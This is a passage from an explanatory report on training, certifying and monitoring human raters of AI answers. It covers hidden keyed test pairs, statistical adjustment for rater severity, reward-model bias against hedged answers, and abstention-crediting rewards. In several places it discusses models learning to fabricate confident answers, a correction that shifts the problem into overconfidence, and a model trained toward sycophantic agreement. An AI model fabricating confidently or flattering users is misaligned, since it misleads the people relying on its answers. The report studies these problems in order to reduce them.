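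Asking raters to choose before they see the critique should limit the damage a wrong critique can do. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The *EduPanel* experts could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's assessment, and they changed only 21 per cent of the 312 ratings affected by planted errors. About a sixth of these changes, roughly 11, went in the wrong direction. The experts also seldom changed their ratings when the AI was right, so the precaution may lose some of the benefit of correct critiques. Keeping both choices would at least let the developer see how often a critique changed a rater's mind and whether the change was justified.

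### An hour of training or an hour of checking

The earlier example of the fabrication-reward rate can show what each hour buys. In that example, raters miss 70 per cent of fabrications. They choose 85 per cent of the ones they miss and 20 per cent of the ones they recognise. Suppose also that:

- a quarter of all pairs contain a fabrication like the 1822 answer
- looking up the answer adds three minutes to a pair and cuts the miss rate to 10 per cent
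- an hour of training in the standard cuts the share of recognised fabrications that raters choose from 20 to 5 per cent.

An hour of checking covers 20 pairs, five of which contain a fabrication. Raters would choose about 3.3 of those fabrications without checks and about 1.3 with them, so the hour prevents about two bad labels. An hour of training prevents only one bad label in every 89 pairs, but the effect lasts as long as the rater remembers the standard. Training matches the hour of checking after about 173 pairs, or roughly six hours of work at two minutes a pair.

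Over 1,000 pairs, the results would be:

| What the company adds | Extra hours | Bad labels | Bad labels prevented per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 164 | – |
| Training | 1 | 153 | 11 |
| A check on every pair | 50 | 66 | 2 |
| Training and a check on every pair | 51 | 33 | 2.6 |
| Training and a check on 40% of pairs | 21 | 57 | 5.1 |

The last row assumes that raters pick their checks well enough to cover 80 per cent of the fabrications.

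Training prevents bad labels far more cheaply than checking does, but training alone leaves most of them in place. It works better when raters also check answers. An hour of training prevents 11 bad labels among raters who do not check and 34 among those who check everything, because raters who check recognise more of the fabrications.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google's raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. At $20 an hour, the training would cost $20 per rater, plus the trainer's time, and checking all 1,000 pairs would cost $1,000. Expert checks could cost far more. The scientists who assessed AI and human reviews spent about nine and a half minutes on each criticism, which would cost about $48 at the top advertised rate of $300 an hour.

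These error rates are invented, so a developer should replace them with its own test results. The calculation also leaves out that checking confirms correct answers and so reduces needless hedging. The developer should also consider who bears the cost of training and checking. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier, a company that recruits raters, warned in job advertisements that pay rates might be lower during onboarding and could be zero. Unpaid training looks free in a company's accounts, as does checking if raters earn a fixed amount per task, but both take up raters' time without compensation.

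### When to check and when to stop

Checking 40 per cent of the pairs captures most of the benefit only if raters choose the right ones. They should ask whether their choice between the two answers depends on a fact they do not know, rather than go by tone. If one answer gives 1811 and the other gives 1822, the choice depends on the date. If both give 1811 and one adds a needless hedge, a rater who already knows the date has nothing to look up.

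Raters also need to practise dealing with unclear results. Someone who searches for the Bell Rock may find the year 1810, when builders finished the tower, and wrongly conclude that "1811" is false. Training could cover cases like these:

| Result of the search | What the rater should do |
|---|---|
| A reliable record says keepers first lit the lamp in 1811 | Cite it and apply the ranking |
| One source gives 1810 and another 1811 | Read what each date refers to before marking either answer false |
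| The date is false, but no source mentions the storms | Mark the storms "can't tell" and reject the answer because of the date |
| Nothing reliable on the date before time runs out | Mark it "can't tell" and pass the pair to someone with more time or expertise |

A no-skip rule does the most damage in the last case, because a rater who has to choose will favour either the confident answer or the abstention out of habit. Jain's raters could answer "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but the researchers asked them to try to avoid both. A labelling programme could instead pay raters the full rate for a "can't tell" that comes with a record of their search.

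But it should not simply delete those pairs. The questions raters fail to settle will most often be obscure ones, where a model is also likely to invent an answer. Without those pairs, the reward model would have to extrapolate from easier examples to score such answers.

Raters who will use an AI aid in their normal work should also practise with it, and some of the practice critiques should be wrong. One critique might object to a correct "1811", and another might praise the detail in the 1822 answer. The feedback would then show raters which critiques they should have checked, and the developer would learn how often raters follow bad advice before it affects the preference data.

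## Certifying raters and watching for drift

Raters may finish training without learning the standard, or learn it and later stop applying it. Organisations that run large writing and speaking tests face the same problems with their scorers. They test scorers before letting them start and keep testing them while they work, partly with items that the scorers cannot tell apart from ordinary ones.

### Deciding who may start

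*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes how ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL, certifies its raters. Raters first study benchmark responses, which are real answers that illustrate each score. They practise on other answers that experts have already scored, then take a certification test on their own. Anyone who fails can retrain and try once more, but a second failure rules them out for that shift. Those who pass must requalify at the start of every later shift. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education also gives its scorers two attempts to qualify for each question.

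To pass a typical certification test on a six-point essay scale, a rater must match the experts' scores exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and be more than one point away on no more than two. Attali (2016) tested whether novices could reach roughly this level with very little training in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*. He recruited 48 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one, so the same essays served as both practice and test. An exact match earned three points and a near match earned one. The pass mark was 38 points, which a rater could reach with ten exact matches and eight near matches.

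The session took 32 minutes on average, and 18 people passed. Fourteen of them then scored 100 more essays, which 16 experienced raters had also scored. The newcomers' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the true scores, against 0.88 for the experienced raters. But Attali had calculated the true scores by averaging the experienced raters' own marks, which favoured that group. The two groups' scores predicted the same candidates' performance on a second essay about equally well. The newcomers' scores also depended less on essay length, which can sway raters much as an exact date can.

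Attali's study had no untrained comparison group, so the half-hour session may have taught people to score essays or only identified those who already could. Selection probably accounted for some of the result, because even among the 14 who passed and finished, test scores had a correlation of 0.73 with later accuracy. A labelling company could use a short test to find out cheaply which raters are likely to be accurate.

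The usual pass mark would not work for preference labels. A rater choosing between two answers can't score a near match, and guessing gets half the pairs right. The 60-pair test at the end of the training session described earlier could serve as a certification test if the company required at least 20 correct choices out of 24 on each main kind of pair. The chances of passing would be:

| Correct choices when one answer is a fabrication | Correct choices when the plain answer is right | Passes first time | Passes within two attempts |
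|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 97% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 70% | 1% | 2% |
| 100%, by always choosing caution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that each attempt uses new pairs and that raters don't improve between attempts. Raters also need time to look things up, because almost nobody would pass without it. In the earlier worked example, trained raters chose 61 per cent of fabrications when they did not check and 13 per cent when they checked every pair.

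ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) says no single certification threshold suits every test, and recommends comparing raters' certification results with their later accuracy. That comparison is misleading if it includes only people who passed, because their certification results are too similar. ETS suggests a special study in which people who failed also score under normal conditions. A labelling company could run such a study and keep the failed raters' labels out of the training data.

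### How long training lasts

In Davis's *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, 20 experienced English teachers scored TOEFL speaking recordings once before training and three times afterwards, over about three weeks. Training brought their scores closer to one another's and to the reference scores. Further experience made little difference, although accuracy continued to rise slightly. At the start of each session after training, the teachers reviewed the scoring guide and listened to examples, so the study does not show how well they would have done without reminders. It also had no untrained group, so some of the initial improvement may have come from practice.

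*The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016) reports that the most accurate raters returned to the examples more often and took longer to decide. This is a reason to keep a few worked pairs on the labelling screen and to avoid rewarding speed, although it does not prove that slower work or more reminders would improve other raters.

Studies over longer periods have mixed results. *Rater Characteristics and Rater Bias* (Lumley and McNamara, 1995) compared raters' severity on the speaking part of an English test for health professionals, at two training sessions 18 months apart and at a live test after the second session. Raters still differed substantially after training, and their severity varied between occasions. Lumley and McNamara concluded that the effects of training may not last long.

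A rater's severity can also change within days. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 trained raters who scored writing by 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. At the end, the raters rescored the work from the first day. Ten of the 16 had become significantly more severe or more lenient.

*Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no significant overall drift among raters of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds, but individual raters' severity was unstable. Some raters can become harsher while others become more lenient, so a company that watched only the group's average could miss these changes.

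All three studies measured severity, which rarely affects which answer a rater prefers. A change in how strongly a confident tone sways a rater would matter much more, but no published study appears to have tracked this over time. The three studies therefore give a labelling company good reason to keep testing its raters, but they don't show how often to retrain them.

### Adjusting for severe and lenient raters

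A company can also correct for some differences between raters statistically. The usual method is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the result of several influences, or facets:

log[P(c+1)/P(c)] = item quality − rater severity − dimension difficulty − step threshold

Here P(c) is the chance that a rater gives score c, and P(c+1) is the chance of the next score up. The item is the answer, and the dimension is the quality being judged, such as truthfulness. The step threshold represents how hard it is to move from one score to the next.

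Suppose that two raters score an answer from 1 to 3 for truthfulness. The answer's quality is 1.5 and the dimension's difficulty is 0.5. The threshold is −1 for the step from 1 to 2, and +1 for the step from 2 to 3. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of giving a 3 instead of a 2 are 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour. For a severe rater at +0.5, they are −0.5, or about 1.6 to 1 against. Working through both steps gives:

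| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3% | 37% | 60% | 2.57 |
| Severe | 12% | 55% | 33% | 2.21 |

A worse answer, with a quality of 1.0, would average 2.40 from the lenient rater, which is higher than the better answer's average from the severe rater. The model reduces this unfairness by estimating quality and severity together from all the scores. This requires the raters' assignments to overlap. If one team scores only medical answers and another only legal ones, a low average could mean harsh raters or poor answers.

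In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied a version of the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early research on summarising text. This version gave each rater separate step thresholds, which can reveal raters who crowd their scores into the middle of the scale. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 language-model set-ups, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of an article.

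T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two models had received many of its scores from severe raters, including a rater who seldom used the ends of the scale.

The result suggests that the choice of raters can affect which model appears best, but the study had no independent measure of quality, so it does not establish that the adjusted ranking is correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted their statistical model separately to each source of summaries. They do not explain how they put the 19 sets of estimates on a common scale, so some of the change in ranking could come from the method. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

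Most raters in the dataset gave many 7s, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have deserved those scores, or that the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. The adjustment cannot show which explanation is right.

### An error that every rater shares

The Rasch model corrects for differences between raters but not for errors they all share. Suppose the true quality of the confident 1822 answer is −1 and that of the abstention is +1. If fluent writing makes every rater respond as though the 1822 answer were 3 points better, the model will estimate its quality as +2 and rank it above the abstention. The scores depend on the sum of quality and bias, so no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two.

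Keyed items can separate the raters' shared bias from the answer's quality, because experts have established that quality independently. If the experts place the 1822 answer at −1 and the raters' scores imply +2, the shared bias is 3.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a similar outside reference to study nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores at values estimated from human ratings, measured each model's severity on that scale, and found that the models differed systematically from people. Agreement among the models did little to reveal such problems. On a question about violence, agreement was 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet the estimated thresholds between responses were in the wrong order. Because the reference was human opinion, it could show only where the models departed from people, whereas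 a keyed item about the Bell Rock can show that raters are wrong, since its key comes from a historical record.

Preference data need a slightly different formula, because raters choose between answers and do not score them. When A is the more confident answer, a company could use:

log[P(A preferred)/P(B preferred)] = quality of A − quality of B + rater's pull towards confidence

If one rater's pull toward confident answers is 0.5 and another's is 1.5, their choices can show the difference of 1 but not the two values. Adding 1 to both pulls and subtracting 1 from the quality of every confident answer would predict exactly the same choices. To measure the pulls themselves, the company needs pairs whose quality it already knows.

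Selecting raters who agree with one another does not solve the problem either. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, for example, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) selected Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate AI-written summaries. Of the 200 workers tested, 26 passed a qualifying test, and 12 of those also completed about an hour of further work. Eight of the 12 then finished a task comparing the content of summaries. Their agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 among workers who had not been through the selection.

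The selected workers' judgements correlated at only 0.03 with experts' judgements on a random sample of 50 questions from that task. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantial, and Zhang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from it. Their results do show that workers can reach high agreement without evidence that they are accurate. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.83 with the experts', which suggests that the experts' judgements were at least predictable.

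Zhang and colleagues had scored the workers' qualifying test against expert answers, so they had not selected workers for agreement alone. But in that test workers answered yes-or-no questions about single summaries, while in the later task they judged how much of one summary appeared in another. Davis also found that teachers distinguished recordings less well when they compared them in pairs than when they scored them individually, perhaps because they had to remember the first recording. A certification test for preference labelling should therefore use pairs of answers on the normal labelling screen.

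### When working conditions change raters' choices

A shared bias may also grow or shrink with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Under their framework, if stress affects 20 per cent of labels and raises the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points within them, the overall preference rises by 3 points. For a pair that raters had split evenly, the best-fitting reward difference would then be about 0.12, which further training could amplify.

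Hiring ten times as many raters would not reduce this shift if the same share of labels were affected. Shared conditions also make the average less precise. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels would carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures to illustrate the effect, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

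The framework is a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no results yet. Its proposed pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to test whether certain measures of emotional style are reliable. The pilot would not include raters, so it could not show that stress had changed their choices. A direct test would follow individual raters as their exposure to distressing material increased, using data that companies do not publish.

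The hypothesis concerns emotional tone, but a tired or distressed rater might also check fewer dates. A company could test this by comparing raters' results on keyed pairs with their hours of work, recent breaks and exposure to disturbing content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the mix of topics, the model and the instructions may also change over time, and each could alter the labels. Using the same keyed pairs before and after such a change makes the comparison easier. If raters under strain did worse on them, the company should improve their conditions before sending them back for training.

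### A monitoring plan

ETS gives two examples of how many keyed items to include in live scoring. A programme with a stable, experienced workforce used about one in 20, and one that scored only intermittently used one in ten. A labelling company could start with similar shares and adjust them after a trial:

| Part of the plan | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Hidden keyed pairs | 1 in 10 for new or returning raters, and 1 in 20 for settled ones |
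| Mix of keyed pairs | 40% that measure the fabrication-reward rate, 40% that measure the needless-hedge rate, and 20% with two equally confident answers |
| Retraining trigger | 9 or more errors in a block of 40 keyed pairs of either main kind |
| Group review | A rise of 5 percentage points in either error rate from one week to the next |
| Check for drift | Old pairs added back each month without a label to identify them |
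| Expert check | A random sample of each rater's ordinary pairs |

The trigger of nine errors is a compromise between catching poor raters and disturbing good ones. A rater with a true error rate of 10 per cent would reach it by chance in 1.5 per cent of blocks, while one with a rate of 30 per cent would reach it in 89 per cent. Someone who labels for six hours a day at two minutes a pair would complete a block of each kind in about six working days if one pair in ten were keyed, or about 11 if one in 20 were.

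If 200 good raters each completed a block of both kinds, about six would trigger an alarm by chance. The company should therefore start by talking with the rater and providing some practice, not by dismissing them. The rater should then pass a new certification test, because individual feedback has had mixed results in the studies Attali reviews. Experts should also check a sample of the rater's recent labels. If many are wrong, the company should replace all the labels from that period, a step ETS recommends considering when raters are inaccurate.

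A change across the whole group needs a different response. Fifty settled raters would label about 900 keyed fabrication pairs in a five-day week, so a 5-point rise would be unlikely to be chance. The cause might be an unclear new instruction, a broken search tool or a shorter time limit, and retraining individual raters would not fix any of these.

The monthly check can use ETS's method of mixing old responses with new ones and having raters score them again. In one of ETS's examples, the programme investigated any score level at which the average had moved by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. For preference labels, the company would compare how often raters chose each answer the first time and the second time. This works even for pairs without a key, but keyed pairs are still needed to show whether a change in raters' choices is an improvement.

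Experts should also look at ordinary pairs, because keyed items tend to be unusually clear. McClellan explains that testing organisations choose unambiguous examples, which leaves out borderline cases. In labelling, though, an item with an unambiguous key can still be hard. The Bell Rock's date is certain, but a rater who does not look it up can easily get it wrong. The keyed set should include many such pairs.

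When most raters fail a keyed pair, the company should check the historical record again and keep the pair if the key is right. Removing such pairs automatically would be a serious mistake in labelling, because a pair that most raters get wrong may be the one that exposes their shared bias. In one ETS example, staff reviewed any item with two possible scores if fewer than 80 per cent of raters matched the key, but they did not remove an item on statistics alone.

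Keyed pairs are useful only if raters treat them like any others. McClellan advises giving no indication of which responses are keyed, so that the test captures normal behaviour. The company can tell raters that hidden tests exist without identifying them. It should place them at random and draw them from the same topics and models as ordinary pairs. Several patterns would suggest that raters have begun to recognise them:

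| Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters do much better on old keyed pairs than on new ones of the same kind | The new pairs are harder |
| Raters are much more accurate on keyed pairs than on ordinary pairs that experts recheck | The ordinary pairs include more borderline cases |
| Raters choose much faster on keyed pairs, or search only on those pairs | The topics are unusually familiar or obscure |
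| Many raters suddenly start getting the same pair right | A recent training session covered that fact |

No published trial appears to have tested how well these signs work. Comparing results on old and new pairs is probably the most useful. The company can make the comparison fairer by writing a large batch of keyed pairs, choosing half at random for immediate use and saving the rest. If raters later get 92 per cent of the used half right but only 75 per cent of the saved half, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

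Feedback can also reveal which pairs are keyed. A rater who learns that they got the Bell Rock pair wrong knows that it was a test, and may tell colleagues. Once the company has discussed a pair with a rater, it should stop using that pair as a hidden test, and can use it in training instead. The replacement, like the original test items, should come from the current model. The company should reserve a small group of older pairs for the monthly check and never give raters feedback on them.

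## Testing whether the model fabricates less

Well-trained and closely monitored raters help a developer only if their labels change the model. A lower fabrication-reward rate makes that more likely but does not guarantee it, because the labels affect the model's answers only through a reward model and a second round of training.

### From a rate to a reward gap

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of what a given fall is worth. If raters prefer the fabrication in a share f of pairs, the score difference that best fits their choices is ln(f/(1 − f)). A positive gap rewards fabrication and a negative one rewards honest uncertainty. For the earlier example, in which untrained raters miss 70 per cent of fabrications, the gaps are:

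| What the training changes | Fabrication-reward rate | Reward gap | Effect on the odds of fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | +0.64 | × 3.6 |
| Raters learn the standard | 61% | +0.45 | × 2.4 |
| Raters detect more fabrications | 39.5% | −0.43 | × 0.43 |
| Raters do both | 29% | −0.90 | × 0.17 |

The last column assumes that training reaches its exact optimum with β at 0.5. Teaching raters the standard removes about 30 per cent of the gap, but fabrication still earns more reward, so further training would make the model fabricate more than it did at the start. Training would reduce fabrication only if the rate fell below one half.

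The calculation assumes that the reward model can recognise fabrications, but real preference data also include confident answers that are true. Suppose that a quarter of confident answers are fabrications, that raters prefer the correct ones to an abstention 85 per cent of the time, and that the reward model cannot tell the two apart. Confident answers would then win about 80 per cent of comparisons with untrained raters, and 74 per cent once raters detected more fabrications. The reward gaps would be +1.39 and +1.03, so the reward model would still favour answering confidently every time, even with raters who rejected most fabrications.

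Labels from trained raters could also teach the reward model to favor hedging in general, when the raters only meant to reject fabrications. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tuned a reward model on control data in which the preferred answers happened to be longer and more hedged. The correlation between an answer's extra hedges and its extra reward rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers differed in other ways too, so hedging may not explain the whole change.

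Finally, what a model learns depends on more than the gap. Other stages of training may encourage or discourage guessing, and the scale of the rewards also matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different language models.

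### How reward models treat hedges

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues measured the bias against hedges in five reward models, using four sets of questions that ranged from school arithmetic to graduate-level subjects. They compared plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an older model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones.

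Fein and colleagues then removed the bias from inside the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. The researchers took the lists for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that mainly represents hedging. For any new answer with the list h, they subtracted the part that lies along p:

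h′ = h − (p·h)p

If a reward model represented each answer as a list of only two numbers, the plain 1822 answer might be (0, 3) and the hedged one (2, 3). The direction p would be (1, 0), and the correction would turn both lists into (0, 3), so the answers would get the same score.

Averaging the published results over all five models and all four sets of questions gives:

| How often | Before | After |
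|---|---|---|
| A hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one | 17% | 60% |
| A hedged correct answer beats a plain wrong one | 44% | 66% |
| A plain correct answer beats a hedged correct one, on questions the reward model had ranked correctly | 92% | 65% |
| A plain correct answer beats a hedged correct one, on questions it had ranked wrongly | 81% | 40% |

Before the correction, "I think it was 1811" would typically have lost to a plain "1822", but afterwards it would usually win. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that where the reward model could identify the right answer, the needlessly hedged version now won about a third of the time, up from 8 per cent. A labelling company would call this a rise in the needless-hedge rate. The models still usually scored plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on the rest, so the correction did not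 simply make them favour caution.

The correction left average accuracy on a general test of reward models unchanged at 70.1 per cent. In one of the newer models, it also shrank the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers from 3.65 to 3.03, which would weaken the effect of the reward unless the developer lowered β to match. A related correction, for stated levels of confidence, raised the correlation between the confidence level that the model favoured and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker version of the correction avoided that drop.

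The study examined finished reward models, so it does not show how much of the bias came from raters. It also did not include training a language model on the rewards corrected for hedging, and a better reward model does not always produce a better language model.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model against one of the reward models from the earlier study and subtracting points for every extra token (a word or part of a word). With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change in either case, so a developer who used only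 multiple-choice tests would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in confidence.

Hedges make answers longer, which may explain the result. "1811" is much shorter than "I think it was 1811, though I am not certain", so a length penalty also penalizes expressing doubt.

The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the trained model writes new answers, which may exploit features that were harmless in the fixed set. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend trying a corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and excessive agreement with the user as well as accuracy.

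Rater training changes the reward through the labels, but it could fail in a similar way. Raters who learn to distrust unsupported detail may start to prefer short answers, and a model trained on their labels could then drop its hedges along with the details. Testing only the raters would not reveal this. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that one training course changed people's choices as intended but led to comparatively poor driving.

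### The missing trial

A trial that followed the effect of training from the raters to the finished model would have these steps:

1. The developer randomly assigns raters to the course or to a control course of equal length, with the same pay and amount of practice, on an unrelated matter such as formatting.
2. Both groups label the same pairs of answers from the current model, with the same instructions, search tools and time limits.
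3. Both groups also label hidden keyed pairs, which the developer keeps out of the training data.
4. The developer trains one reward model on each group's labels, then tunes a copy of the same language model against each reward model.
5. Both language models answer the same new questions. Some are questions that the starting model usually gets right, and others are ones it usually gets wrong. Graders who do not know which model wrote an answer record whether it is correct, false, hedged or an abstention, and rate how useful it is.

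Each pair of answers should go to only one rater in each group. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges on two sets with the same total number of labels, and got better results from 50,000 pairs labelled once than from 5,000 labelled ten times. The evidence is indirect, because they also used a different training method for each set and the labels came from an AI system.

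The number of raters depends on the size of the effect that the developer wants to detect. For a fall in the fabrication-reward rate from 65 to 55 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.45)/0.10² ≈ 372 independent judgements

If each rater labels 50 keyed pairs and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.1, the developer must multiply the number of judgements needed per group by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs about 2,200 judgements from 44 raters.

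Training the reward models takes many more labels than that. If each of the 88 raters also labelled 500 ordinary pairs at two minutes a pair, each group would produce 22,000 labels. At $20 an hour, this labelling would cost about $29,000 in wages. That is a modest sum for a leading developer, so cost alone does not explain why nobody appears to have published such a trial.

It is easy to test two language models on thousands of questions, and about 3,500 each would be enough to detect a fall in fabrication from 30 to 27 per cent. But with only one reward model per group, that difference might come from a few unusual raters or from randomness in the training. Lamparth and colleagues repeated each of their training runs four times with different random starting points. A rater trial could also vary the raters, by dividing each group into four teams of 11 and training a separate reward model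 on each team's labels. This would leave only 5,500 labels for each reward model, but it would show whether the benefit recurs with different raters.

A short training run might miss a real effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After 750 training steps, the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance. If such a blatant reward had no clear effect, a null result from slightly better labels would be weak evidence that the labels don't help. To check for this problem, the developer could add a small group of models trained on labels altered to favour every known fabrication. If even those models fabricated no more than the others, the trial could not have detected the effect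 of the course.

The trial should also count abstentions directly rather than infer them from a model's stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models rarely increased their abstentions as the penalty for errors rose, even when they could have used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Explicitly instructing them to use it made almost no difference.

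Measuring all three stages would help the developer find out where a failure occurred:

| Raters | Reward models | Language models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better | No better | No better | The course did not work |
| Better | No better | No better | The reward models cannot recognise what raters found by checking |
| Better | Better | No better | The tuning was too short, or other training outweighed it |
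| Better | Better | Fewer fabrications but more needless abstentions | The models learned general caution |
| Better | Better | Fewer fabrications and equally useful | The course worked |

### Changing the reward without retraining the raters

Rater training also has to be compared with methods that don't involve changing the raters. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an early one in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models favoured high scores, even when the answers were otherwise identical. They then made a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both the chosen and the rejected answer in each labelled pair, and further trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

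Their other method leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the reward during tuning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The model gets more reward for stating high confidence when r is above the average and low confidence when r is below it.

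Both methods improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the adjusted reward cut one model's average mismatch from 0.17 to 0.05, with slightly higher accuracy. It helped much less on arithmetic problems that the model had to answer without showing its working. The model got only about a tenth of those right, and the mismatch was still 0.80.

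Both methods work without new labels, but they don't check whether an answer is true. Suppose the running average is 1 and the confident 1822 answer earns 2 because raters have liked similar answers. Stating a confidence of 0.9 would raise its reward to 2.8, while stating 0.2 would lower it to 1.4. The adjustment would make the model more confident in its fabrication. Leng and colleagues' methods would therefore work better with labels from raters who reject fabrications, so they complement rater training more than they replace it.

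Developers could replace the raters with AI judges, but these have biases of their own. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a reference answer and asked them whether another answer was correct. Adding a hedge to correct answers from GPT-4 cut the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7 to 73.7 per cent, and the share that a small Llama model accepted from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. One judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted slightly more of these answers when they had a hedge. When the judges compared two answers, all five chose correctly less often if only the correct answer had a hedge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 88.3 per cent, and the small Llama model's from 77.0 to 46.8 per cent.

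Nine people did a version of the same task. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent on plain answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. They judged correctness rather than stating a preference, and each version had only 100 answers. Still, the result suggests that people who can see the right answer may need little training to judge hedged answers as accurately as plain ones.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4V favoured hedges when it rated answers about images, so a developer cannot assume which way a new judge will be biased. Training a judge on human labels does not remove the raters' bias either. Li and colleagues trained judges to predict the share of raters who would prefer each answer, so a perfect judge of this kind would reproduce a 65.5 per cent preference for fabrication.

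### Rewards that credit abstention

Automatic rewards are the strongest alternative to rater training because they can use the truth directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. Its training method, a common one, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A simple right-or-wrong reward gives −1 to both a fabrication and an "I don't know" in the same group, so the model learns nothing from the difference, whereas the three-way reward scores the abstention one point higher.

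The table shows results for one small Llama model, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. The abstention column is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
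| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half, and the model gave only about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions than the original model. The right-or-wrong reward produced more correct answers but eliminated abstention. No published course for raters has shown an effect close to this size on a model, although the comparison is not entirely fair because *TruthRL* trained and tested its model on the same kind of question.

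The three-way reward also fixes the threshold for answering at 50 per cent, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. It proposes an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the model's estimated chance of being right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, starts from an abstention reward of 1 − p and gives errors a reward of zero. Both papers reward abstention more on harder questions, but under these formulas a model still does best to answer when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A developer who wanted a threshold of 75 per cent would need a heavier penalty for errors.

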